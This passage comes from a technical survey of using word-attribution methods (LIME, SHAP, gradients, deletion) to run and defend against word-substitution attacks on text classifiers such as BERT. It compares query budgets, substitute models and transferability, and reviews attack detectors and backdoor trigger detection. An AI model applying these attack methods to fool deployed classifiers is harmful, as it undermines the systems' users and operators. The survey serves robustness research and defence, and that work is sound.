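Chen and colleagues don't explain this reversal. Random synonyms may rarely flip the zero-shot model's label within the limits on changes and similarity, which would leave attacks that depend on them without a good starting point. A ranking would then justify the calls it needs by providing one. But the reversal comes from only one language model, and LimeAttack lost its lead once Chen and colleagues had trained that model for the task.

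## Explaining a substitute model when the target cannot be queried freely

A tester who can query the target only a few times can rank the words on a substitute model, as VIWHard does. They train or download a classifier for the same task and assume that the target depends on the same words. Because they have the substitute's probabilities and weights, they can use any ranking method, including deletion, LIME, SHAP and gradients, without using up the query budget.

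In the experiments so far, rankings from a substitute beat random order but seem to be worse than rankings from the target itself. Texts altered to fool a substitute usually don't fool a different classifier. Most of the classifiers tested date from 2018 to 2020, and one experiment covers language models from 2024.

### Two assumptions

A tester can use the substitute only to rank the words, then try replacements on the target. This works if both models rely on the same words. Or the tester can build the whole altered text using the substitute and send the target only the finished version, which works if the same replacements make both models misclassify the text.

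Suppose both models rank "dull" first in a hostile review, and the tester replaces it with "dreary". The substitute, which had no examples of "dreary" in its training data, switches to positive, but the target was trained on the word and still predicts negative. The substitute's ranking holds for the target even though the replacement fails on it. A tester who tries replacements on the target would notice this and try "tedious" next.

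Conversely, if the target's score for a text is close to its decision threshold, altering the text may flip the label even though the target ranks the words quite differently from the substitute.

### A selector trained on similar reviews

*Explain2Attack* takes only the ranking from a substitute, which consists of two networks. A selector picks $k$ words from a text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The aim of training is

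$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S; Y), \qquad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X), \quad |S| = k$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the selector, $X$ the text, $Y$ its label and $X_S$ the chosen words. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the chosen words reveal about the label. It is too hard to compute directly, so training maximises a lower bound on it by improving the classifier's predictions. Picking words is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful slope, so a layer called Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth random approximation.

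After training, the tester discards the classifier and keeps the selector, a convolutional network that scores every word before the picking step. Ranking the words by these scores takes one pass through the selector for a text of any length and no queries to the target. The attack then replaces words much as TextFooler does, so comparing the two mostly tests the selector against TextFooler's deletion ranking.

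The researchers attacked classifiers of film reviews from IMDB, MR and Amazon, and trained each selector on a different set of reviews from the target's. Each cell gives the result with deletion followed by the result with the selector:

| Target and texts | Selector's training data | Accuracy after attack (%) | Calls | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | Yelp | 11.88 / 11.32 | 981 / 874 | 18.7 / 22.0 |
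| BERT, MR | Amazon | 13.59 / 13.34 | 182 / 184 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
| CNN, IMDB | Yelp | 0.60 / 0.61 | 444 / 405 | 5.8 / 9.1 |
| CNN, MR | IMDB | 1.50 / 1.31 | 113 / 109 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| CNN, Amazon | IMDB | 3.92 / 3.97 | 379 / 349 | 5.0 / 6.5 |
| LSTM, IMDB | Amazon | 0.04 / 0.06 | 500 / 441 | 7.6 / 11.3 |
| LSTM, MR | Amazon | 2.06 / 2.27 | 118 / 114 | 2.5 / 2.9 |
| LSTM, Amazon | IMDB | 2.15 / 2.38 | 393 / 369 | 7.0 / 8.7 |

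The two rankings flip almost the same number of labels. For BERT on IMDB, which was 92.18% accurate before the attack, the success rate is 87.7% with the selector and 87.1% with deletion. The selector needs 3% to 12% fewer calls than deletion in seven of the eight cases and slightly more in the other.

Deletion uses roughly 216 calls to rank the words in an average IMDB review and the selector uses none, but the selector reduces the total on IMDB by only 107 calls with BERT, 60 with the LSTM and 40 with the CNN. The search for replacements must therefore have taken 109 to 176 more calls with the selector's order, which cancelled between half and four-fifths of the expected reduction. The selector's order also led the attack to change more words in all eight cases, so it seems to be worse than the order from deletion.

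*Explain2Attack* instead presents its number of calls per changed word as a strength, but this number is lower partly because the selector changes more words. With the LSTM on IMDB, calls per changed word fall from 65.8 to 39.2, while total calls fall by only 12% and the number of changed words rises by about 50%.

One possible reason for the extra changes is that the selector is trained on the reviews' true labels rather than the target's predictions. It learns which words reveal a review's sentiment, but the target may rely on other words. The selector is also unlikely to pick "boring" once it has picked "dull", because the second word adds almost no information about the label, even though an attack may have to change both.

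### When the training data is less similar

The researchers expect better scores when the substitute's training data is closer to the target's, but they didn't test this. They report only the substitute dataset that gave the best result for each target, so their figures don't show how quickly the ranking deteriorates as the two domains diverge. In practice, a tester would also need to query the target to find out which dataset works best.

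Similarity of subject only loosely predicts which dataset trains the best selector. For IMDB film reviews, the best selector was trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses when the target was BERT or the CNN, and on Amazon film reviews when it was the LSTM. Yelp has 560,000 training reviews and the Amazon set has 25,000, so the amount of data may have mattered more than the subject. All four datasets contain reviews labelled positive or negative, and a selector trained on news would probably do much worse.

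*Explain2Attack* has no random-order baseline either. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* fills part of that gap. Its attention scores indicate how much weight a separate network gives each word. The researchers trained this network on Yelp to attack IMDB classifiers, on IMDB to attack Yelp classifiers, and on SNLI to attack MNLI classifiers. One of their tests used the attention scores alone to order the words, with BERT as the target:

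| Texts | Success, random (%) | Success, attention (%) | Words changed, random (%) | Words changed, attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.5 | 94.0 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Yelp | 87.3 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| MNLI | 88.8 | 92.4 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

A ranking from another model and another dataset therefore carried over to some extent. On IMDB, the attention order took more calls to the target than the random order (851 versus 508), even though computing attention scores requires none. The words with high attention may have more synonyms to try.

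### Training the substitute on the target's answers

A tester who is willing to make some calls to the target in advance can train a substitute on its outputs. In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained the selector to reproduce the target's class probabilities instead of the true labels. They argue that the number of calls per attack reflects the quality of the ranking, because an attack with a better ranking reaches the decisive words sooner.

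In the researchers' first version, the target classifies the substitute's training reviews. This reduced the calls in three of four cases, for example from 403 to 346 for the CNN on IMDB. In the fourth case, the LSTM on IMDB, calls rose from 440 to 653, which by the researchers' own argument means the ranking got much worse. Accuracy after attack changed by no more than 0.14 points in any case.

These counts leave out the calls needed for training. For the LSTM on Amazon reviews, the new selector saved about 33 calls per text. If the target had to classify all 25,000 IMDB training reviews first, the tester would need to attack about 765 texts to save as many calls as training used.

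The second version uses the target's answers on 5,000 of its own test reviews. It reduced the number of calls in two cases, by 20 and 11.5, and slightly increased it in the other two. These small reductions may not come from a better ranking, because the training formula, as printed, compares the substitute's prediction for one review with the target's prediction for a different review. Unless Hossam and colleagues paired the reviews in some way they don't describe, the best the substitute could do is give every review the same average probability, and the selector would learn nothing about words.

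### How closely two models rank the same words

Attack results are indirect evidence about the rankings, because they also depend on the replacements. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared the rankings directly. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same pretrained encoder (the part that turns text into numbers), data and settings, varying only the random starting values of the final layers. A substitute is unlikely to be this similar to a closed target.

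They took the top quarter of the words from each ranking and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. They used only texts that both classifiers assigned to the same class. They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one, which had the same pretrained encoder but random final layers. The averages over four datasets and four encoders, in per cent, were:

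| Ranking | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For Kernel SHAP, a similarity of 65% means that the two lists share about 79% of their words, far more than the roughly 25% that two random lists would share (a similarity of 14%). Still, even near-identical classifiers disagree on about a fifth of the top words. The similarity ranges from 50% for RoBERTa on IMDB to 75% for DistilBERT on the same reviews. Some of the disagreement could come from Kernel SHAP's random sampling rather than from the classifiers.

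Gradient-norm rankings agree just as well when one classifier hasn't learned the task. Most of their agreement must therefore come from the shared encoder, and a tester whose substitute uses a different encoder could lose it. Kernel SHAP's agreement falls from 65% to 29% in the same comparison, so more of it reflects what the classifiers learned. That is a reason to try SHAP on a substitute even when gradients are available, though Zafar and colleagues didn't compare classifiers with different encoders.

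Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy causes some of the disagreement. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", one classifier may rely mainly on the first and the other on the second. Ranking sentences instead of words can help. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP picked exactly the same top quarter of sentences for two equivalent BERT classifiers in 53% of IMDB reviews. Sentence rankings were more stable than word rankings in most tests, but a tester who replaces single words still has to choose among the words in each sentence.

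*Explain2Attack* also assumes that a word matters about as much in one dataset as in a similar one. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) supports this. It found that the scores of words shared by its four semantically similar datasets correlated strongly between datasets for all four attribution methods. One of those methods had done poorly when the researchers removed the words it ranked highly, so agreement between models doesn't show that a ranking is good. The correlations also cover only words that the datasets share, while an attack depends on how words rank within a single text. Retraining BERT from a different random start changed the scores only to a limited extent, but more on longer sentences.

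A simpler substitute model avoids the variation between training runs. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), a study of French journalism, found that training a model on hand-chosen text features always produced the same solution, and so the same explanations. That model was slightly less accurate than the language model. A tester who used such a model as the substitute would get the same ranking every time, but could not be sure that it holds for the target.

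### Small language models in place of large ones

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, used small language models to explain large ones, including GPT-4o. They ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on each small model with 1,000 samples per input, then measured fidelity, or how accurately the resulting linear model predicts the large model's answers on altered inputs. Explanations from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed on GPT-4o itself.

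High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the substitute ranks words in the same order as the target. If 80% of the altered texts keep their original label, a linear model that always predicts that label agrees with the target 80% of the time, however it ranks the words.

The method also includes two checks. First, the tester compares explanations from the small and large models on up to 50 inputs, which can take 50,000 calls to the large model. Then, for each input to be explained, the small model must give the same answer as the large one, which takes one call to check. If the answers differ, the explanation has to come from the large model directly. Liu and colleagues want to reduce the cost of explaining many inputs, and on short film reviews they reduced it about fourteenfold for GPT-4o. A tester with a tight query limit couldn't make enough calls for the initial comparison.

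Liu and colleagues' experiment on shortening prompts is a more useful test for ranking. They ranked the worked examples in GPT-4o's prompts by Kernel SHAP and removed the least important ones until performance fell too far. On average over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples with GPT-4o's own ranking, 55.4% with the small model's ranking and 45.9% in random order. They write that the small model achieves 91.7% of the large model's result, but it achieves only about 65% of the large model's improvement over random order. This is good evidence that part of a ranking carries over between language models, but the experiment ranked whole examples in a prompt, not the words of one text.

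### Altered texts carry over less than half the time

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested the second assumption on 63 classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They used either PWWS or a genetic algorithm to alter texts until they fooled one classifier, then gave 500 of the altered texts to each of the others. The table shows the percentage of PWWS texts from AG News that also fooled a second classifier. "BERT" includes RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have a similar design.

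| Texts altered to fool | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 35.7 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Fewer than half of the texts that fool one classifier also fool another of the same type. About a third of the texts that fool BERT also fool the older networks, but texts made to fool an LSTM or a CNN rarely fool BERT. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type classifiers spread their reliance over more words, so replacing a few words is less effective. How a model splits text into words, parts of words or characters had the most influence on whether texts that fooled one model also fooled another, followed by the type of network.

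Results on other attacks are similar. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* reports that altered IMDB reviews lowered a second classifier's accuracy by 18 to 20 points. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes short phrases that mislead an LSTM when added to a text. These phrases also reduced BERT's accuracy by 14% to 51%, and that of an LSTM trained on a different set of film reviews by 18% to 34%.

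Combining several substitutes helps a lot. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of six classifiers and measured how much each synonym replacement shifted them, on average, over the training texts. They ranked the resulting replacement rules by strength and applied the strongest matching ones to new texts, changing at most 30% of the words, without querying the target. On AG News, the rules had a success rate of 69.0%, averaged over all 63 classifiers, while PWWS reached 69.1% with 176 queries per text. For BERT-type targets on MR, the rules reached 58.3% and PWWS 78.5%.

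The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because they keep changing words until they reach the limit, while PWWS stops when the label flips, and because the 63 targets include the classifiers that produced the rules. But the rules also worked on three unseen models that classify sentence pairs, flipping 68.4% to 73.8% of the labels, compared with 67.7% to 75.8% for TextFooler.

Yuan and colleagues also built rules without a classifier, using how often each word occurs with each label in the training data. These rules flipped 79.0% of the labels on MR and 39.6% on AG News. Models trained on the same data seem to learn the same accidental word patterns, which would partly explain why both rankings and altered texts transfer between models. A substitute trained on other data would miss patterns found only in the target's training data.

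### LIME proposed as a replacement for gradients

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, propose using LIME in place of gradients in text attacks. They use LIME to rank the words on a classifier they can query, then replace the top word with synonyms from WordNet, moving on to more words if necessary. They test the altered texts on several substitute models and send the target only those that fool at least half of them. The attack therefore depends on the altered text also fooling the target, as well as on the ranking.

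The main test uses one sentence, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", which the classifiers label negative. Chiramal and Soh made 12 variants by replacing "Poor", and singled out "short stability" for a test of transfer. In that test BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA were the substitutes, and Funnel, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa were the targets:

| Classifier | Share of the 12 variants that fooled it | Probability of "positive" for "short stability" |
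|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 74.8% |
| DistilBERT | 0% | not fooled |
| ELECTRA | not tested | 50.8% |
| Funnel | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa | 8.3% | 91.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | not tested | 50.2% |

"Short stability" fooled two of the three substitutes and all three targets. But two of those targets, RoBERTa and Funnel, were already in the main test, where exactly one of the 12 variants fooled RoBERTa, with a confidence of 91%. That variant was almost certainly "short stability", in which case its success on RoBERTa in the transfer test is the same result again. XLM-RoBERTa is the only new target, and its label barely changed, at 50.2%.

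The variants "hapless stability" and "inadequate stability" also fooled two of the three substitutes, so they passed the same screening. If "short stability" was the only variant that fooled RoBERTa, neither of these did. Passing the screening was a poor guide to whether a text would fool RoBERTa.

The reporting is also incomplete. An appendix lists only eight variants of the sentence, one of which just changes "Poor" to "poor". According to the appendix, those eight fooled a substitute 17 times in total, but the percentages in the main test imply 16 times for all 12. Perhaps the appendix counts a different set of classifiers.

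Several replacements change the meaning. "Short stability" isn't normal English, and "hapless" and "piteous" match "poor" in the sense of "deserving pity". An applicant's "poor credit history" becomes a "short credit history", which is a different fact, so a classifier may be right to change its answer. In a film review, "bore all the rest" becomes "yield all the rest", apparently because WordNet treats "bore" as the past tense of "bear".

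The test also can't show whether LIME ranks words well. The sentence has only eight words, so deletion would have ranked them with nine calls, and even a random order would soon have reached "Poor". Chiramal and Soh don't compare LIME with deletion, a random order or a gradient ranking. Attacks without gradients also already existed. PWWS needs neither gradients nor access to the model's parameters, although Chiramal and Soh motivate LIME by saying it needs both.

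They could have run the gradient comparison easily, because all their classifiers came from Hugging Face, which distributes models with their weights. They could have used those weights to rank the words in each sentence by gradient, then replaced the words in that order with the same synonyms. Their work shows that a tester can run the whole procedure, but it does not show whether LIME's ranking is as good as a gradient's.

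## Test sets, robustness scores and attack detectors built on attributions

Developers and auditors can also use attributions to find or fix a classifier's faults, by writing new test texts, finding words that the classifier wrongly relies on, estimating its robustness and detecting altered texts.

Two research groups each tried LIME and SHAP for writing test or training texts, and both got better results with LIME. A robustness score computed from LIME weights has worked on image classifiers, but its inventors didn't test it on text. Some attack detectors score well, but most of them need the classifier's weights. The classifiers in this section are mostly LSTMs and BERT-type models from 2020 or earlier.

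### Writing new texts around influential words

Most attacks described so far edit an existing text, often making it read oddly. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) instead uses a language model to write a new text around the words that influenced the classifier.

One way to build a test set is to start with texts that the classifier labels correctly and keep the 20% of words with the highest attributions. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is then trained to reproduce each text from its influential words and its label. To generate a test text, GPT-2 is given a set of influential words with the opposite label. For film reviews, this could mean asking for a positive review built around "dull" and "plot". A classifier that relies on "dull" alone would mislabel such a review.

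The black-box version finds the influential words with LIME, using 2,000 samples per text. The white-box version uses integrated gradients, with a sequence of padding tokens as the baseline.

The targets were a RoBERTa classifier that detects hate speech and a DeBERTa classifier that judges sentence pairs. For comparison, the researchers also ran TextFooler and HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to swap words. Crowd workers judged 150 texts from each method, deciding whether each one read naturally and what its true label was. In the table, the second classifier is a BERT model trained on other data. The last column shows how well the hate speech or sentence-pair classifier did on a separate, difficult test set after further training on the 150 texts. It gives the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. All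 figures are in per cent:

| Task and method | Judged natural | Fooled the target | Fooled the second classifier | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, no added texts | – | – | – | 55.01 |
| Hate speech, TextFooler | 53 | 69 | 59 | 55.59 |
| Hate speech, HotFlip | 27 | 30 | 55 | 55.92 |
| Hate speech, LIME | 67 | 30 | 55 | 55.90 |
| Hate speech, integrated gradients | 73 | 21 | 36 | 56.69 |
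| Sentence pairs, no added texts | – | – | – | 76.95 |
| Sentence pairs, TextFooler | 57 | 57 | 46 | 76.82 |
| Sentence pairs, HotFlip | 64 | 33 | 38 | 76.98 |
| Sentence pairs, LIME | 73 | 31 | 43 | 76.98 |
| Sentence pairs, integrated gradients | 89 | 27 | 42 | 76.97 |

The LIME version fooled the classifiers more often than the integrated gradients version in all four comparisons, so working without the classifiers' weights didn't make the test texts less effective. The clearest difference was on the second hate speech classifier, where the rates were 55% and 36%, a gap of about 28 texts in 150. The integrated gradients version produced more natural texts, though only the difference on sentence pairs (89% against 73%) is too large to be due to chance. TextFooler fooled the target classifier much more often than either version, but its texts read less naturally.

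Training on the new texts improved the sentence-pair classifier very little. For hate speech, F1 rose by 0.89 points with LIME and 1.68 with integrated gradients. These gains are small, and Gabriel and colleagues report a single training run.

Some of the fooling rates for hate speech depend on a generous rule, which counted a text as toxic if at least one of three workers thought it was. One sentence that counted as fooling the classifier expresses approval of a vaccine's popularity but uncertainty about whether this would be good for democracy. The classifier labelled it harmless, as many readers would.

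Gabriel and colleagues also didn't try giving GPT-2 random words from the same texts, so it isn't clear how much the attributions contribute and how much comes from asking for the opposite label. The choice of attribution method seems to matter, because they mention in an appendix, without giving figures, that SHAP looked less promising than LIME in early trials.

### Finding words the classifier has wrongly learned

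A classifier may learn that "enjoy" means a positive review because the word appears mostly in positive reviews. It will then misclassify a sentence such as "Hard to say who might enjoy this". In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) use attributions to find such words and build training examples from them.

The tester needs a set of labelled texts that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each text that the classifier gets wrong, LIME or SHAP identifies the word that most supported the wrong answer. The tester adds this word to the front of texts that the classifier gets right and keeps every text whose predicted label changes. For instance, adding "enjoy" to the front of "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

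All of this works with label-only access, so an auditor can find the words and build the texts without the weights, then pass them to the developer, who retrains the classifier. A developer can retrain on altered texts from any attack, including LimeAttack, but most attacks start from texts the classifier gets right and leave out its existing mistakes.

Some of the words do change a text's meaning, so Bayer and colleagues tried two filters. One drops any word that flips more than 30% of the texts in a class. The other, the indicator filter, drops any word that also explains more than 1% of the correct predictions for the class.

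They trained DistilBERT on several standard tasks, with and without the new texts, and tested it on Adversarial GLUE, a collection of altered texts that people had checked. The table shows accuracy in per cent. SHAP and the first LIME column use no filter, and the last column adds texts from BERT-ATTACK instead:

| Task | No added texts | LIME | LIME, indicator filter | SHAP | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
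| SST-2, film reviews | 32 | 46 | 45 | 39 | 43 |
| RTE, sentence pairs | 58 | 80 | 64 | 47 | 56 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 55 | 78 | 73 | 56 | 62 |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 59 | 66 | 63 | 51 | 64 |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 36 | 58 | 59 | 37 | 50 |
| MNLI, new kinds of text | 29 | 38 | 44 | 31 | 41 |

Training on the unfiltered LIME texts raised average accuracy from 45% to 61%. BERT-ATTACK's texts raised it to 52%, and SHAP's lowered it to 44%. LIME beat SHAP on all six test sets, by 7 to 33 points.

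Bayer and colleagues noticed that the words selected with SHAP had little to do with the label. In principle, the method needs such words, because an irrelevant word can't change a text's true class. But if SHAP's estimates were noisy, the classifier may not have relied on those words either, in which case training on them wouldn't improve it.

The test sets are small. The accuracies on QQP are all multiples of 1/78, so the largest gain, 23 points, amounts to 18 more question pairs classified correctly. A gain of that size is still unlikely to be chance. A bigger uncertainty is how many texts each method added to the training data. One word can flip the classifier's prediction on many texts, as "strain" did with 1,511 positive film reviews, so the LIME method may have had far more training examples than BERT-ATTACK.

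The experiment also doesn't compare LIME with deletion as a way to pick the words. The poor results with SHAP show that the choice of words matters, but a simpler ranking might have found the same words as LIME.

Retraining on the texts from the indicator filter lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by 0.1 points on SST-2 and 1.8 on RTE. Bayer and colleagues argue that classifiers can score well on this test data by relying on the same misleading word associations they learned from the training data. "Strain" appears in 70 negative and 36 positive training texts, and in three negative and no positive validation texts. A classifier that stops treating "strain" as negative gains nothing on those validation texts and may lose a point or two.

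Two annotators checked 100 original and 100 altered texts per task. They agreed with the given labels of the altered texts 75% of the time on SST-2, 73% on QQP and 78% on QNLI, about 12 points less than for the original texts. On the other three test sets, agreement was about the same for the altered texts as for the originals, or higher. Roughly one text in eight seems to have acquired a wrong label on half of the test sets, although Bayer and colleagues describe the quality as very high. The indicator filter missed some of these texts, including "enjoy but it could have been worse", which was still labelled negative.

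The altered texts often fooled other models. On the altered SST-2 texts, a second DistilBERT was 19% accurate, BERT 34% and RoBERTa 62%. They transferred to BERT more often than the texts from the synonym attacks in the previous section, fewer than half of which fooled another classifier. Shared training data probably helped the attacks transfer here too.

### A robustness score from LIME weights

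The usual way to measure robustness is to attack a classifier and see how often it still gives the right answer. Vora and Samala, whose use of LIME weights in place of a gradient came up in the first section, wanted a measure that needs no attack, no labels and no model weights. Their "brittle-score" is the average size of the LIME coefficients:

$$B = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\beta_{ij}\right|$$

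Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $d$ the number of features in each, and $\beta_{ij}$ the LIME coefficient of feature $j$ in input $i$. A classifier with a lower score should be more robust, because small changes to its input have less effect on its output.

Vora and Samala tested the score only on image classifiers. They compared it with published figures for robust accuracy, another name for accuracy after attack. For each dataset, the table shows the least and the most robust model:

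| Dataset | Models | Robust accuracy (%) | Brittle-score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.0 and 66.6 | 0.6028 and 0.5956 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 4.0 and 36.9 | 0.6073 and 0.5977 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.0 and 38.1 | 0.74341 and 0.74309 | 0.04% |

The score ranks the models correctly on all three datasets, apart from one tie on CIFAR-10. An order this consistent over 15 models is very unlikely to be luck. But the differences in score are tiny: on ImageNet, the scores of two models with robust accuracies of 26.2% and 38.1% differ by 0.00005. An auditor who gets slightly different scores for two new models would first have to measure how much the score varies when LIME is rerun on the same model.

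A change in the classifier's confidence can also outweigh these differences. If every probability from a two-class text classifier moves halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.2 becomes 0.35, every LIME coefficient halves, and so does the score. The classifier still gives every text the same label and is exactly as easy to fool. A classifier that ignores its input and always returns 0.6 would get a perfect score of 0.

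On text, the brittle-score also counts useful sensitivity as a fault and doesn't directly measure the harmful kind. It uses LIME, which measures the effect of removing words, and a good sentiment classifier should react strongly when "dull" is removed from a review. A text attack instead replaces "dull" with a synonym, which should have no effect.

The score also takes many model calls to compute. Vora and Samala used 3,000 images per model for the two CIFAR datasets and 1,000 LIME samples per image, or 3 million calls per model. In the experiments on short film reviews described earlier, TextFooler used about 51 calls per text on BERT. A tester who can see the probabilities could therefore attack nearly 59,000 such reviews with the same number of calls and measure robustness to that attack directly.

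### Attributions as the input to a detector

An attack detector decides, before the classifier's answer is used, whether someone has altered the text. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built one for images by training a second model on SHAP values from inside the image classifier. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted the idea to text.

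Huber and colleagues trained a BiLSTM classifier, attacked it with PWWS, and computed SHAP values for the original and altered texts. They cut or padded each text to 100 words, which gives 100 SHAP values per class, so a news item with four possible topics becomes a list of 400 numbers. The detector takes only these numbers as input and learns to separate the altered texts from the rest. For the detector, they tried a small neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine (SVM).

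Half of the texts in each dataset were altered, and the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing. The last column shows published F1 scores for FGWS, an earlier detector that looks for unusually rare words:

| Texts | Number of texts | Neural network | Random forest | SVM | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| IMDB | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
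| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |

The SHAP detectors beat FGWS on both datasets where a comparison exists. Huber and colleagues also claim to outperform other defences, but the figures for those defences measure how often a hardened classifier labels attacked texts correctly. They can't be compared directly with scores for detecting altered texts.

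The detector needs little data. Its F1 score stopped rising after about 3,000 training texts for the random forest and 4,000 for the neural network. Huber and colleagues say this result comes from IMDB in one place and from AG News in another. It must come from AG News, because the experiment used up to 10,000 texts and they had only 3,580 from IMDB.

It transfers poorly to other data:

| Trained on | Tested on IMDB | Tested on SST-2 |
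|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Yelp | 0.71 | 0.66 |

F1 equals accuracy in all 12 of the main results, which suggests that the researchers averaged it over altered and unaltered texts. If so, random guessing would score about 0.50, and the detector trained on SST-2 scored lower than that on IMDB. Only the detector trained on Yelp kept a useful part of its performance. Huber and colleagues call this promising but not proof that the method generalises.

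The even split between altered and unaltered texts also makes detection look easier than it would be in use. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind, and one text in a hundred is altered. Out of 10,000 texts, it catches 90 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flags 990 of the others, so about one in twelve flagged texts is altered.

It isn't obvious what the detector learns from the attributions. Huber and colleagues plotted the AG News attributions in two dimensions and found four clusters, one per topic, with most of the altered texts together in a separate cluster. The classifier's confidence may explain this. PWWS stops as soon as the label flips, so the classifier's confidence may be low on many of the altered texts. The Shapley values for a class add up to the difference between its probability and the average probability, so the detector can recover the confidence from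 them. Adding the predicted class to the input made no difference, but the researchers didn't test a detector given only the probabilities, which would make SHAP unnecessary if it did almost as well.

A detector of this kind also depends on altered texts having unusual attributions. However, *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) reports altered texts whose explanations stay close to those of the original texts.

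Huber and colleagues call the detector model-agnostic because the second model makes no assumptions about the first, but they computed the attributions with Deep SHAP, which needs the first model's weights. A company protecting its own classifier has those weights. Someone running a detector on top of another company's API would have to estimate the Shapley values by sampling. With twenty random word orders, each incoming 100-word text would take about 2,000 calls, and the estimates would vary from run to run.

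### Cheaper signals and later detectors

Deleting words one at a time can give a detector similar information for about one classifier call per word. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) trains a detector on the changes in the classifier's raw scores as each word is altered in turn, sorted by size. The paper also uses SHAP, but only afterwards, to explain the detector. The first three changes in the sorted list had the most influence on the detector's decision, which makes sense if an attack typically replaces two or three words.

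Other detectors use information from inside the model. *TextShield* (2023) combines several measures of word importance to detect altered texts, then tries to correct them. In *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) train a detector on word frequencies and on statistics of each text's word scores, such as their mean and skew. Its median F-score was 92% on BERT and RoBERTa, with four datasets and seven attacks. This test was broader than the SHAP detector's, which covered one attack on a BiLSTM.

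The scores come from the model's attention, the weight it gives each word when processing the others. Sabir and colleagues call one set of scores integrated gradients, but their printed algorithm averages the gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights. The algorithm uses no baseline or path, so the result is little evidence about integrated gradients as the first section defined them.

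Two detectors from 2025 use word rankings differently. They rank the words to decide which ones to mask, and then look at how the classifier reacts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, first describe a version without a ranking. It masks each word in turn and asks a language model such as BERT for $k$ words that could fill the gap. Its score is the share of the refilled texts that get a different label:

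$$S(x) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[z(u_{ij}) \neq z(x)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $u_{ij}$ is the text with the $j$-th suggestion in place of word $i$, and $z$ is the predicted label. If an attacker has replaced "dull" with a rarer synonym, the language model will often replace it with a common word, and the label returns to negative. An unaltered text should keep its label, so a high score suggests an attack.

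This version works with labels alone, but a 100-word text with three suggestions per word takes 300 calls. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of calls by masking only the words with large gradients, which requires the classifier's weights. In tests on four classifiers and four attacks, this detected altered texts about as well as masking every word, or better. A deletion ranking could in principle replace the gradient, though it would need the classifier's probabilities. It would take about 100 calls to rank the words and 60 more to test the top 20, about half as many as masking every word.

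Tuck and Verma also mask the most important words, but they measure how much the model's internal representation of the text changes. Their detector was over 85% accurate. For attacks that replace whole words, it tended to do better when the ranking was better at finding the altered words, which is direct evidence that ranking quality matters for detection. This detector, too, needs access to the model's internals.

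*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) tested attributions on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants trigger words in the training data so that any text containing them gets the wrong label. The classifier was an ensemble, which classifies many copies of a text with random words missing and takes a vote. The paper reports that its own attributions found 89% of the trigger words in IMDB reviews, compared with 49% for ordinary Shapley values. But the researchers computed the ordinary values on the single model inside the ensemble, because using the whole ensemble would have taken too much computation. Some of the gap may therefore come from the two methods explaining different classifiers.

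## Whether LIME gives the same ranking twice

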